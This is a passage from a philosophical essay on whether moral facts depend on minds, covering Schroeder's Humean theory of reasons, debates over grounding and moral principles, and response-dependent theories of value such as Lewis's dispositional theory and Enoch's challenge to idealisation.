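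Schroeder grants that his theory seems to threaten the objectivity of morality. Many people think that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, no matter what they are like. If reasons always depend on what people are like, we may have to say that nothing is wrong, that wrongness is relative to certain people, or that some people have no reason to avoid doing wrong. John Mackie accepted the first conclusion, Gilbert Harman the second and Philippa Foot the third. Schroeder tries to avoid all three by arguing that some reasons can be explained by almost any desire. He also denies that the weight of a reason must match the strength of the desire that explains it, so someone who cares very little may still have a weighty reason.

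Gregory illustrates the idea with a man who wants a comfortable journey to work. It may rain, and a friend with a car might give him a lift, so he has a reason to make friends. He is less likely to make friends if he is a murderer, so he has a reason not to murder anyone. Nearly any other desire would also give him a reason not to murder anyone. Removing one desire at a time would therefore not show that the reason depends on his desires, because the others would still support it. We would have to remove all of them to see the dependence.

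This would give morality some of the authority a realist wants, since everyone who wants anything would have a reason not to murder. Gregory objects that the view also implies reasons that nobody has. For Schroeder, anything that helps explain why an act would promote a desire is a reason for the act. The government's maintenance of the road to work helps explain why friends with cars are useful, but it isn't a reason to make friends. Neither is the fact that cars don't usually contain mischievous rhinoceroses. At best, such facts are background conditions. Gregory suspects that tightening Schroeder's definition to exclude them would also exclude the reason not to murder.

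Even if the argument works, it leaves a doubt about relevance. The man's reason not to kill his neighbour concerns lifts to work, and the neighbour's interest in staying alive plays no obvious part in it. A realist usually wants the neighbour's life to matter whatever the people around him want, which is more than a guarantee that everyone has some reason not to kill him.

### Cudworth's objection

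The refined criterion requires a further principle, and some theories seem unable to supply one. Theological voluntarism is the view that whenever someone ought to do something, it is because God has commanded it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Explaining the Reasons We Share*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth objected that voluntarists cannot explain why anyone ought to obey God's commands. A command to obey commands would not help. The duty to obey must therefore be basic, which means that God's commands do not create every duty.

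In *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, Schroeder replies that the objection assumes what he calls the Standard Model of normative explanation. On this model, we explain why you ought to do something by showing that it is a way of doing something else you ought to do. You ought to catch the 8.15, for instance, because that is how to keep your promise to be in Leeds by ten. If every explanation had to follow this model, Schroeder argues, Cudworth's objection would also refute many other moral theories. Someone who thinks all obligations come from a social contract, for example, would have to explain the obligation to keep the contract.

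The Humean theory faces the same problem, which Schroeder addresses in the précis of his book. On the Standard Model, Ronnie's desire would give him a reason because he has a more basic reason to do what he desires. But no desire could coherently explain that basic reason, so the theory that desires explain all reasons would be false. Schroeder therefore rejects the model. On his view, the desire explains the reason because having a reason just is being in the right sort of psychological state, so no principle about fulfilling desires is needed.

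A voluntarist could likewise say that being obliged just is being commanded by God. The refined criterion distinguishes this voluntarist from one who accepts Cudworth's conclusion and believes in a basic duty to obey. For the second voluntarist, God's commands matter somewhat as a promise does, and her view does not make morality depend on God at every level. The two might agree about every act and every command, but only the second thinks that something independent of God explains why the commands matter.

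The table applies the refinement to all seven cases. A dash means that no attitude need make the right-maker count.

| Case | What counts for or against the act | Attitude that makes it count | Principle that might explain this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | The kick hurts the dog | – | – |
| Intention | The speaker means to deceive | – | – |
| Consent | The surgeon cuts the patient open | The patient's agreement, or lack of it | People have authority over their own bodies |
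| Custom | The widow remarries | The village's disapproval | None, on the threatening reading |
| Divine love | The act shows respect for parents | The gods' love | None, unless we have a basic duty to please the gods |
| Ronnie | There will be dancing | Ronnie's desire | We have reason to do harmless things that we want to do |
| Ideal observer | The thing relieves suffering | The observer's approval | None, unless some independent standard makes the approval matter |

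The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity supports part of this. It considers the view that your reasons depend on what an ideally rational version of you would want, and that what counts as rational is a normative fact that no mental fact explains. The entry does not count this view as mind-dependent, because the relevant desires must meet a standard that doesn't depend on minds. The last row of the table allows for an ideal observer theory with such a standard.

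A relativist, however, can fill the gap in the row for Custom with the principle that people ought to do what their culture approves of, as long as she denies that anyone's approval makes the principle true. The village's disapproval then matters for the same sort of reason as a patient's agreement. We may find her principle much less plausible than the one about bodies, but that doesn't make it depend on minds. If she instead says that the principle is true because cultures approve of it, she holds the view that the threatening reading of Custom was meant to describe.

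The rows with dashes are no more secure. Two people may agree that it is wrong to kick a dog because the kick hurts it, and neither may think that anyone's disapproval counts against the kick. Asked why pain counts against anything, one says that it just does, which is the kind of answer Fogal finds natural for basic principles. The other says that pain counts because human beings have come to care about it, and that it would stop counting if they no longer did. They agree on the right-maker but disagree about what makes the principle true.

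## Whether moral principles themselves rest on minds

People who disagree about why pain counts against anything disagree about a normative principle. Such a principle is a general truth that links non-normative facts, such as the fact that a kick hurts a dog, to normative ones, such as the fact that the kick is wrong. Before we ask what makes principles true, we need to know how they relate to the acts they cover. On one appealing view, a principle is part of what makes an act wrong. The dog's pain would then be only part of what makes the kick wrong, and a realist could say that this partial dependence on minds doesn't undermine objectivity.

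### When mental facts are the whole ground

Morton gives the name Completeness Matters to the proposal that a normative fact is mind-dependent only if mental facts fully ground it. The proposal has some appeal because realists and their opponents seem to disagree about whether mental states alone can explain why acts are right or wrong.

Rosati proposes a related condition in *Mind-Dependence and Moral Realism* (2017). She suggests that when philosophers define moral realism by mind-independence, we should take them to exclude views on which all moral facts are either identical to non-moral facts of a certain type or fully grounded in them. The condition applies to whole theories, so a realist can admit that some moral facts depend on minds. The identity clause excludes the view that being wrong simply is being disapproved of. *Non-Naturalistic Realism in Metaethics* describes non-naturalism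 in similar terms, as the view that moral facts are neither reducible to non-moral facts nor entirely grounded in them.

Suppose that Rosati's condition concerns mental facts. Whether it rules out utilitarians as realists then depends on what we count as a moral fact. A utilitarian thinks that happiness fully grounds the rightness of every right act, so if only facts about particular acts count, she can't be a realist. But the principle of utility also looks like a moral fact. If it counts as one and doesn't rest on anyone's mind, then not all moral facts are grounded in mental facts, and she can be a realist.

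Completeness Matters doesn't allow this escape, because we apply it to one fact at a time. The utilitarian can believe in mind-independent moral facts only if happiness is just part of what makes a particular act right, and something non-mental completes the ground. Morton considers two candidates for the non-mental part. The first is another moral fact about the act, but it would have grounds of its own, and we would have to ask whether those were all mental. The second is a non-moral fact, such as that the act saved a life. This doesn't seem to combine with a mental fact, such as that I wanted to do it, because the two look like rival explanations or answers to different questions.

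I think this last point is hasty. If well-being includes physical health, health and happiness do combine to make an act good. But it would be strange if adding health to an account of well-being made ethics objective.

That leaves a principle. Slightly condensed, the rest of his argument runs:

1. Suppose that principles are among the grounds of particular moral facts.
2. A principle states the full grounds of the moral facts it covers.
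3. Those grounds are either entirely mental or not.
4. If they are entirely mental, Completeness Matters implies that the moral facts are mind-dependent.
5. If they are not, the principle must name itself as one of the grounds, since the principle was supposed to supply what was missing.
6. But principles do not name themselves as grounds. The principle of utility mentions happiness, not the principle of utility.
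7. So if principles are among the grounds, Completeness Matters leaves no room for mind-independent moral facts.

One could resist step 2 by treating the principle of utility as a bare generalisation, "every act that maximises happiness is right", which doesn't mention grounds. Morton replies that a generalisation is plausibly true because of its instances, and each instance is true partly because a particular act is right. If the generalisation also helped make that act right, the act's rightness would help ground itself.

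### Whether principles help to make acts right

Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, also denies that principles are partial grounds, though he isn't concerned with mind-dependence. He considers the principle that breaking a promise is prima facie wrong, meaning roughly that it is wrong unless something outweighs it. If the principle is that breaking a promise *makes* an act prima facie wrong, then the broken promise is already enough to make the act prima facie wrong, and the principle is redundant as a further ground.

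If the principle is only that, necessarily, every act of promise-breaking is prima facie wrong, it is the wrong sort of fact to explain anything. Nobody would explain why a ball is red by saying that it is red and round and that, necessarily, whatever is red and round is red. A defender could include the principle among the grounds it lists, but Berker argues that such a principle could never be fully stated, because each statement of it would contain another.

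Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, think this overlooks a third role. On their view, a full explanation of why a lie is wrong contains the fact that it was a lie, the principle that lying is wrong, and the resulting fact that this act is wrong. They compare principles to causal laws, which help to explain why a dropped cup falls but aren't among the causes. Similarly, the fact that the act was a lie may be the only ground of its wrongness, but we still need the principle to connect the two. Enoch, in *How Principles Ground*, defends the view Berker attacks, that you ought to send a paper by the deadline because you promised to and because you ought to keep your promises.

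If principles are part of the full explanation, one might revive Completeness Matters by requiring that the whole explanation, including the principle, be mental. This criterion would correctly count a utilitarian who thinks her principle holds whatever anyone thinks as believing in mind-independent moral facts. But suppose someone thinks that health and happiness together make acts right only because she endorses the principle that they do. Health isn't mental, so the criterion would also count her as believing in mind-independent moral facts, even though she thinks nothing would be right without her endorsement.

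### Asking what grounds the principle

Morton himself classifies a particular normative fact by the principle that connects it to its non-normative grounds, not by how much of its explanation is mental. On his account, a principle is mind-dependent just when it is grounded in mental facts that do not themselves depend on normative facts, and a particular normative fact is mind-dependent just when its principle is. The fact's grounds may therefore be entirely mental without making it mind-dependent.

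Suppose a hospital manager lets parents sleep on the children's ward, and no other choice would have produced more happiness. Suppose also that the principle "maximise happiness" is true whatever anyone thinks. Then the happiness of the parents and children makes her decision right, and it would be right even if they all rejected the principle.

Suppose instead that the principle is true only because a woman called Ada endorses it. Under the principle, the parents' happiness still makes the decision right. But if Ada stopped endorsing the principle, and endorsed nothing else that covered the case, the decision would no longer be right, even though everyone on the ward would be just as happy. Ada can be mistaken about which decision produces the most happiness, but not about whether happiness is what matters. A manager who doesn't share her attitudes can reasonably ask why her endorsement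 should bind him.

The act is right on the same grounds in both versions, and all of those grounds are mental. Completeness Matters therefore treats the versions alike, whereas on Morton's account only the version with Ada is mind-dependent. The puzzle about utilitarians then disappears, because accepting the principle of utility doesn't commit anyone to a view about what makes it true.

One might object that the two versions cannot have the same grounds, because in the second the happiness on the ward isn't enough without Ada's endorsement. But Morton's formulation of principles allows grounds that don't guarantee what they ground, much as a cause guarantees its effect only given the laws of nature. Many philosophers think full grounds do guarantee what they ground, so they will count Ada's endorsement among the grounds. Counting it as a ground wouldn't save Completeness Matters, because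 happiness and endorsement are both mental, and the first version would still count as mind-dependent.

Morton also has to explain why particular moral facts would inherit dependence on minds from moral principles, especially as he denies that the principles are among the grounds of those facts. He suggests, without committing himself, that principles govern moral explanations in the way that laws govern causal ones. If the law of gravitation held only because we believed in it, the path of a baseball would depend on our beliefs, even though no belief was among the causes of its flight. He admits that the analogy isn't conclusive.

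A view that Fogal and Risberg call moral platonism would make the inheritance easier to understand. On this view, "lying is wrong" attributes wrongness to a kind of act, and for a particular act to be wrong is just for it to belong to a wrong kind. If attitudes made the kind wrong, every act of that kind would owe its wrongness partly to those attitudes.

Morton's wording needs a small correction. He says that a normative fact is mind-dependent just when "some principle" connecting it to its grounds is mind-dependent, but he should require this of *every* connecting principle. An act may be wrong both because it causes harm and because it breaks a promise, with only the principle about promises resting on attitudes. Morton himself says that the act's wrongness is then mind-independent, since the principle about harm is enough to secure it.

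With that correction, the account fits most first impressions of the seven cases. The mind-dependence in Pain, Intention and Consent is harmless as long as the principles about suffering, deceit and authority over one's own body aren't true because of anyone's attitudes. The mind-dependence in Custom is harmful if the relativist's principle of deferring to one's culture itself rests on approval. If it doesn't, the account implies that the wrongness of remarriage is mind-independent even though it comes and goes with the villagers' opinions, which many people will find hard to accept.

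Ronnie's case is less clear. One could say, on Schroeder's behalf, that Ronnie's desire grounds the principle that dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go to a party. But as Berker notes, almost everyone agrees that principles cannot essentially mention a particular person. A general principle would say that whenever doing something promotes a person's desires, she has a reason to do it, and Schroeder's theory does not imply that anyone's desires make this principle true. So on Morton's account, one of his own standard examples may be mind-independent, unless he allows principles about individuals.

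### Two kinds of grounding

A rival account distinguishes the utilitarian from the relativist without appealing to principles. It relies on Kit Fine's distinction between normative grounding, as when pain makes a kick wrong, and metaphysical grounding, as when being red makes a shirt coloured. On this account, a normative fact is mind-dependent if and only if mental facts metaphysically ground it. The utilitarian says only that happiness normatively grounds rightness, so she can deny that rightness is mind-dependent.

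Under Divine love, the piety of a daughter's tending her father's grave has two explanations. The normative explanation is that the act honours a parent, and the metaphysical explanation is that the gods love it. These don't compete, since they concern different relations. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore keep the everyday explanation of why Euthyphro's act was impious and still say literally that the gods' love makes acts pious, without needing Morton's reinterpretation.

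Morton sees the attractions of this account but thinks it gives the wrong result when a principle rests on attitudes. In the version of the hospital example with Ada, happiness normatively grounds the rightness of the manager's decision, and Ada's endorsement metaphysically grounds the principle. If nothing mental metaphysically grounds the rightness of the decision, the rival account counts that rightness as mind-independent, despite Ada's role. A defender could add that whatever metaphysically grounds a principle also metaphysically grounds the moral status of the acts it covers. That addition seems sensible, but a defender who makes it concedes Morton's main point, that particular facts inherit their status from principles.

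Ralf Bader's version already gives principles a role. As Fogal reports it, normative laws govern the relation of normative grounding, as metaphysical laws govern metaphysical grounding, but they are not among the grounds of normative properties. Bader and Morton could agree that in the hospital case the happiness is the ground and the principle governs the connection. They would disagree only about whether ethics needs a special grounding relation. Fogal thinks it doesn't, because the two sorts of explanation differ only in that normative laws mention normative properties.

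Berker has a deeper worry about treating normative and metaphysical grounding as two relations. It applies to the view that a principle about normative grounding helps to *metaphysically* ground the wrongness of a broken promise. If the two relations are unconnected, it is a mystery why a fact about one should help to bring about an instance of the other. If normative grounding is just metaphysical grounding with the principle left unstated, then a principle about normative grounding must refer to a principle, and the only one it could refer to is itself.

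This argument doesn't apply directly to Bader, who denies that laws are grounds. But a similar mystery arises for Divine love. Acts that honour parents are supposed to be the same acts that the gods love, and this match needs explaining. If the gods love these acts because they honour parents, that explains the match, but we would then want to know why the gods' love is needed to make the acts pious. Or perhaps the gods' love makes honouring one's parents matter, which is Morton's reading.

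Ordinary language gives little help in deciding whether normative and metaphysical grounding are two relations, because people do not usually mark which kind of "because" they mean. Berker (2018) uses the sentence "an act is pious because it is loved by the gods" as a plain example of grounding, and says that the notion is no more obscure than the word "because". G. E. Moore is also an awkward case. He is a textbook example of a believer in mind-independent moral facts, but he seems to have thought that natural facts, presumably including facts about pleasure, fully ground moral ones. To count him as a realist, we would have to read him as speaking only of normative grounding. Morton, following Stephanie Leary's similar point about naturalism, regards this reading as revisionary.

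### Acts without principles, and principles as summaries

Particularists such as Dancy doubt that there are any moral principles of the kind Morton needs. Suppose a particularist says that this kick is wrong because it hurts the dog, and that no principle connects the hurt to the wrongness. Morton's wording then makes the kick's wrongness mind-independent, because no connecting principle is mind-dependent. The corrected wording makes it mind-dependent, because if there are no connecting principles, it is trivially true that all of them rest on minds. Both results follow from the absence of principles alone, whatever the facts about the dog or anyone's attitudes.

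The same difficulty can also arise for people who believe in principles. In *Moral principles as generics*, Thakral (2023) compares moral principles to "tigers are striped", which is true although some tigers have no stripes. He concludes that principles are ill-suited to determining the moral status of particular acts, though they may be fundamental to how we gain moral knowledge. Someone who agreed could accept that lying is wrong without thinking this principle connects any particular lie to its wrongness.

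The two-grounding account handles particularism better, at least without Bader's laws. A particularist can say that the dog's pain normatively grounds the wrongness of this kick and ask whether anyone's attitudes metaphysically ground it. Morton could borrow the idea by asking what makes it the case that *this* pain makes *this* kick wrong. If the answer is somebody's disapproval, the wrongness is mind-dependent, whether or not a principle covers any other kick.

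That amendment would also suit Berker, who believes in moral principles but thinks they may be summaries. On his view, the fact that this broken promise makes this act wrong doesn't need a principle to explain it. The principle that breaking promises is wrong may hold partly because of many such particular facts, although Berker takes no firm stand on what grounds it. If he is right, Morton has the order of explanation backwards, since a particular fact can't inherit its status from a summary of facts like it. Morton concedes that this inheritance would be perplexing if principles merely described patterns.

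Fogal and Risberg argue that principles cannot be mere summaries. Suppose that Matti is a good person because of certain natural qualities, such as his patience and generosity. Anyone exactly like him in every natural respect must also be good. A principle that helps to explain Matti's goodness would account for this, because it would also apply to Folke, who has the same qualities. But if the connection between Matti's qualities and his goodness is a wholly particular fact, it gives us no reason to expect the same connection in Folke, and it would be a kind of miracle if such facts always matched.

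Berker might appeal to a rule that Gideon Rosen calls Formality. Roughly, if one thing's having a quality fully grounds its being good, then anything else with that quality is good for the same reason. This would guarantee that Folke is good, but Fogal and Risberg ask why someone who thinks that general facts merely summarise particular ones should expect the rule to hold. Rosen says it would be interesting to know why particular grounding facts always seem to fall under general laws. He also doubts that moral facts must follow natural ones in every possible world, and thinks they follow with a weaker, "normative" necessity. But he would still need to explain why moral facts match natural ones wherever that weaker necessity holds.

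*Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* also rejects the idea that principles are generalisations of any kind, partly because principles can explain things that generalisations can't. I think the case of Matti and Folke is a good reason to agree that principles do more than summarise, though someone who thinks it needs no explanation that every crimson thing is red may think the same about this case.

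The amended version of Morton's account faces a further problem if moral principles merely summarise facts about what makes particular acts right. Some metaphysicians, including Karen Bennett and Louis deRosset, think that when one fact grounds another, the first also grounds the fact that it does so. The happiness on the ward would then make the manager's decision right and also ground the fact that it does. If the principle of utility summarised facts like this one, mental facts would ground it, and every utilitarian principle would again be mind-dependent. To avoid this, Morton needs either principles that are more than summaries or a different view of what grounds facts about grounding.

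### Principles without grounds, and principles grounded in essences

A realist may say that nothing makes a fundamental principle true. Fogal and Risberg compare fundamental principles with the fact that seven is prime, which holds independently of how things turn out in any possible world. An ungrounded principle is mind-independent on both Morton's account and the two-grounding account, since nothing mental grounds it in any sense.

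This is the right result for the principle that suffering is bad. But in the case that Rosen put to Morton, the principle about piety and the gods' love is also ungrounded, and the two accounts give different results. On Morton's account, taken literally, piety is mind-independent. On the two-grounding account, piety is mind-dependent if the gods' love metaphysically grounds the piety of each act, and mind-independent if it does so only normatively. That seems the right question to leave open, although a believer who says only that acts are pious because the gods love them may not know how to answer it.

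Other realists think that principles hold because of what moral properties are. Fogal and Risberg report a related proposal from Rosen's work on moral laws. On this proposal, being a lie stands in a special relation to being wrong. It is essential to this relation that whenever it holds and an act is a lie, these two facts together make the act wrong. Fogal and Risberg object that this requires one kind of grounding between properties and another between facts. The proposal leaves room for Morton's question, since we can ask whether lying stands in this relation to wrongness because of anyone's attitudes.

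Berker doubts that essences can explain why particular acts are wrong. Presumably it is in the nature of conjunction that if two claims are both true, then the first is true. But the truth of both doesn't *make* the first true, since a conjunction is true because its parts are. So someone who appeals to essences has to say that, by the nature of wrongness, being a lie makes an act wrong, and not just that every lie is wrong. Berker thinks that even this stronger claim fails to explain why a particular lie is wrong.

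Even if essences can ground principles, they raise a problem for both accounts. Suppose a relativist says that it is part of the nature of wrongness that acts are wrong because people disapprove of them. On her view, the principle rests on a fact about a property, which doesn't seem to be a fact about anyone's mental state. Morton's account would therefore count wrongness as mind-independent, although the relativist's theory looks like a clear case of dependence on attitudes.

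He could say that a principle is also mind-dependent when the essence behind it mentions mental states. But a utilitarian may think it is part of the essence of rightness that acts are right because they maximise happiness. Happiness is mental, so the amendment would count her theory as mind-dependent too. The two-grounding account doesn't obviously separate her theory from the relativist's either. If being right consists in maximising happiness, then maximising happiness seems to ground rightness metaphysically, as being crimson grounds being red. On the relativist's theory, disapproval seems to ground wrongness in the same way. Yet if everyone approved of a cruel policy, they could still be mistaken on the utilitarian's theory, whereas on the relativist's the policy wouldn't be wrong.

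## Theories that define value by responses, actual or ideal

The relativist who says that acts are wrong because people disapprove of them holds the simplest of a large family of theories. Response-dependence is the view that having a value consists in eliciting certain responses from certain subjects in certain conditions. Its usual schema is:

> x is good if and only if subjects S would respond to x with R in conditions C.

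*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) uses a version of the schema for wrongness, in which being wrong is being disposed to produce disapproval in specified beings under specified conditions. If the beings are the members of one village on an ordinary day, the result is the threatening reading of Custom. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) places ideal observer theories and theories based on God's commands or preferences in the same family. So the schema also covers Divine love and Ideal observer, and the three cases differ mainly in what they put in for S and C.

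### Values and colours

These theories are modelled on a familiar view of colour, on which a tomato is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. This definition refers to experience, but people can still be wrong about colour, and objects keep their colour when no one is looking. A colour-blind shopper can be wrong about the tomato, and so can anyone who sees it under an orange street lamp. The tomato also stays red in a closed fridge, because it would still look red to people with normal eyesight if someone took it out into daylight.

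Gert (2013) explains why someone might want a similar account of value. We often think that someone has false moral views even though they are sincere and know what "wrong" means, which suggests that some values are objective. But it is hard to understand how values could exist "out there" with no connection to human sensibilities. Colours seem to be both objective and connected to human sensibilities.

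Mark Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent", and John McDowell both explored the comparison between values and colours. McDowell pointed out that something is red if it *causes* the right experiences, whereas a valuable thing *merits* a response. A rubber snake may frighten everyone who sees it without meriting anyone's fear. In *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, Koons (2003) therefore attacks only theories on which rightness consists in the responses that acts would actually produce. Koons explains that a theory framed in terms of merit does not raise the threat of relativism, because "merits" is itself a normative word.

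A theory that defines value by the responses things merit may not threaten objectivity. If kicking a dog merits disapproval because it hurts the dog, the pain explains why disapproval is fitting, and nobody's disapproval explains why the kick is wrong. Objectivity would be threatened only if attitudes also determined which responses things merit.

Realists about colour can accept the link with perceivers in a different way. Jaffro discusses a move that the philosopher F. H. Bradley described and rejected, which holds that colours belong to things themselves. They appear only to certain perceivers in certain conditions because those are the conditions for detecting them, just as Saturn's moons appear only to people with telescopes. Someone could likewise say that only a sympathetic person notices cruelty, but that her sympathy does not make an act cruel. On this reading, the schema may be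 true, but the responses are evidence of value rather than what constitutes it.

### Lewis's dispositional theory

David Lewis gives the best-known theory on which value consists in responses. "Roughly, values are what we are disposed to value," he writes in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. More precisely, something of the appropriate kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

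On Lewis's account, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't crave them does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that she has vividly imagined what it would be like. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires accurate imagination but not knowledge of every relevant truth. By "we" Lewis means people who are alike in what they would value, and he leaves open how many people are alike in this way.

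Lewis's theory concerns value in general, and would need a further step to reach right and wrong. Smith (1989), who proposed a dispositional theory of rightness at the same symposium, thought such a theory is best derived partly from a theory of value. So the two theories do not compete, though Smith wasn't sure that Lewis's version would yield the account of rightness he wanted.

Lewis's theory allows people to be wrong about what is valuable, because most of us have never vividly imagined most of the things we have opinions about. A man who has always thought solitude worthless might come to desire to desire it once he had a clear idea of a month alone in the mountains. If other people would react in the same way, solitude was valuable all along and he was wrong. But the theory rules out the possibility that we could all imagine a thing perfectly, desire to desire it, and still be wrong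 to think it valuable.

### Do the best judgments track the facts or fix them?

The schema doesn't tell us which side explains the other. Ruth and Thomas agree that God approves of all and only good things, and disagree about why. Crispin Wright proposed what he called the order-of-determination test for disagreements like theirs. It asks whether the best judgments on a subject, those that suitable people make in suitable conditions, track the facts or fix them. Roughly, they fix the facts only if the link between judgment and fact meets four conditions:

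1. We can know the link by reflecting on the concepts involved, without further investigation.
2. We can describe the suitable conditions informatively, and not just as "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
3. Whether the conditions hold does not depend on the very facts that the judgments are about.
4. There is no better explanation of the link on which the judgments merely track the facts.

The fourth condition is there because judgments can be reliable without determining the facts they are about. People are rarely wrong about whether they are in pain, for example, but judging that they are in pain doesn't make it so.

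Colour plausibly passes this test, because we can say what daylight and normal eyesight are without first deciding whether a tomato is red. Shape fails because good conditions for judging shapes already include facts about shapes. For example, to judge whether a field is square, a surveyor has to look at it from several positions while it keeps the same shape.

Wright thought morality fails too, because of the third condition. A good judge of cruelty needs to be sympathetic without being sentimental, and fair to people she dislikes. Whether someone has these traits is a moral question. If moral facts help to determine who the best judges are, the judges' verdicts can't be the source of all the moral facts.

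This helps the realist less than it seems to. Wright's test concerns judgments, and a response-dependent theory can use revulsion or desire instead. Lewis also describes his ideal conditions in psychological terms, so he can meet the third condition. His difficulty is with the first condition, because it is far from obvious that reflecting on the concept of value could assure us that whatever we would want to want, after enough vivid imagining, is valuable.

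### What each choice of subjects and conditions buys

Theories that base value on desires rarely use the desires people happen to have. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Marrying would not benefit her, even though she wants to. He also imagines a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Eating pineapple would benefit him, even though he doesn't want it now.

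The table takes the wrongness of kicking dogs and varies only the subjects and conditions. It assumes that the response is disapproval.

| Whose disapproval makes the kick wrong | Could everyone now be mistaken about it? | Would it stay wrong if people came to approve? | Does the verdict apply to someone who enjoys kicking dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people's, as they are at the time | Only by misjudging what most people feel | No | Yes, but only because others outnumber him |
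| The kicker's own, if he were fully informed | Yes | Yes, if information would still make him disapprove | Only if information would change his attitude |
| An informed and impartial observer's | Yes | Yes, if the observer's character does not change with ours | Yes |
| Most people's, as they actually are now | Only by misjudging what most people feel | Yes | Yes, but only because others outnumber him |

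Defining value by actual responses leaves little room for error, as the example of the approving society showed. Defining it by responses under ideal conditions leaves much more, because a whole society can fall short of those conditions. But much of that room depends on the ideal subject's character, which the word "informed" doesn't specify. A sadist who learns exactly how much a kick hurts may enjoy kicking more. To get the verdict that realists want, the ideal observer theory has to add impartiality.

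### Why idealise at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), Enoch questions whether response-dependent theorists are entitled to appeal to ideal conditions. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to keep her watch's battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch's reading and a well-kept watch is more likely to get it right. But if the reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be right, and there would be no point in charging the battery. Similarly, Enoch argues, it makes sense to improve our responses if they track values that exist independently, but not if they create value.

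Sobel sets out three more justifications that Enoch considers. The first is that idealised theories give more plausible verdicts than theories based on actual desires. Enoch answers that many different theories could be designed to give those verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The second appeals to ordinary practice, such as trying to imagine a new job vividly before deciding whether it would be good for you. Enoch thinks people do this because they implicitly believe in independent values that imagination helps them find. Third, a theorist may admit that our practice assumes independent values and propose her theory as a replacement for that practice. Enoch concedes that his argument does not apply to this revisionary version, and Sobel points out that several leading idealisers, including Lewis, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

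Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines. Information corrects her picture, so what she would want once informed is a response to the actual marriage. The subjectivist therefore has a reason to idealise that does not assume the marriage is already good or bad for her.

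He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might have her rinse her mouth between samples and change the order of the flavours, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste. These precautions don't assume that there is a flavour she ought to like. The procedure does have an independent fact to get right, but it is the non-normative fact of what each flavour is like for her.

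Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealise to get verdicts they have already chosen. It is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so idealising would be a poor way to secure a particular verdict. He also rejects Enoch's suggestion that a subjectivist should start from actual desires so that a person's good isn't alien to her. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it need not find that pleasure alien. If she did, it would make no sense for her to ask the locals which restaurants are good.

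This seems right about personal good, which is Sobel's subject, but it doesn't obviously extend to the ideal observer. Accurate information makes a response more truly a response to its object, but impartiality does not. A mother who wants her own child to win the race may know exactly how losing would feel to the other children. If we discount her preference when we ask who deserves the prize, the natural explanation is that partial people are bad judges of desert. This raises the same problem as the watch, because it assumes that there are facts about desert for a judge to get right. A theorist might say instead that impartiality is part of what we mean by the moral point of view. This would explain why impartial approval counts as *moral* approval, but not why someone outside that point of view should be guided by it.

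Sobel did not persuade Enoch, who asks again in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, why theorists privilege some responses over others. Dorsey, in a talk on the same debate, argues that subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists have supposed. Sobel mentions, but sets aside, the option of saying that informed desires count because they are more rational. This option has a drawback, since "rational" looks like a normative word. Lillehammer, in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, despairs of finding any satisfactory account of reasons that does not rely on an independent normative reality.

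### Contingency, ideal conditions and convergence

In a defence of normative realism in *Inquiry*, Boghossian names three severe problems for Lewis's theory: it makes value implausibly contingent, it has trouble with ideal conditions, and people's responses may not converge. Each problem also applies to other response-dependent theories.

The contingency problem is that human beings might have had different feelings. Koons asks whether there are possible worlds in which kicking dogs is morally required, and thinks it likely that there are if responses determine what is right. Some contingency is harmless, since kicking dogs would be fine if they had armoured sides and enjoyed it. The worrying case is one in which dogs are just as they are now and only the spectators' feelings differ.

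A defender can answer by rigidifying, that is, by tying value to the responses we actually have. On this version, an act is wrong in any possible situation if and only if it would draw disapproval from people with *our actual* psychology. Kicking dogs would still be wrong in a world where everybody cheered it, because people with our psychology would disapprove. "Actually" rules out variation between possible worlds but not change over time, so the defender should also specify the responses we have now. Otherwise, if we became callous next year, kicking dogs could become permissible then.

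Rigidifying makes the wrongness of kicking dogs as stable as we expect the wrongness of slavery to be. But the act is still wrong because we disapprove of it, in that imagined world as much as in this one. The people who cheer can rigidify too. Their word "wrong" would refer to what *they* actually disapprove of, perhaps leaving a dog unkicked, and they could truly say that this would still be wrong if they had been as soft-hearted as we are. Nothing in the theory makes our starting point better than theirs. Lewis himself complained that rigidifying hides the worry about contingency more than it removes it.

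One way to rigidify does make the ground non-mental. Our actual responses might only determine which property the word "wrong" picks out, such as causing needless suffering. The wrongness of a kick would then consist in the suffering. But this position, which Williamson took in reply to Street, is no longer a form of response-dependence.

Perhaps nobody can meet the ideal conditions these theories set. Sobel, who defends informed-desire theories against Enoch, had earlier doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast all her possible lives. In his example, a person comparing possible first kisses would have to experience each one, but after the first few she could no longer know what it is like to be kissed for the first time. If she forgot each kiss before the next, it would be unclear who does the comparing. Lewis's less demanding condition of imaginative acquaintance avoids part of this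 problem, but people who imagine their lives in different orders may still want different things.

Even if someone could meet the conditions, a theorist still has to describe them. If she uses plainly psychological terms, people who meet the conditions may value something dreadful. If she adds that these people must be decent or sensible, she faces the problem that Wright found with moral judgment.

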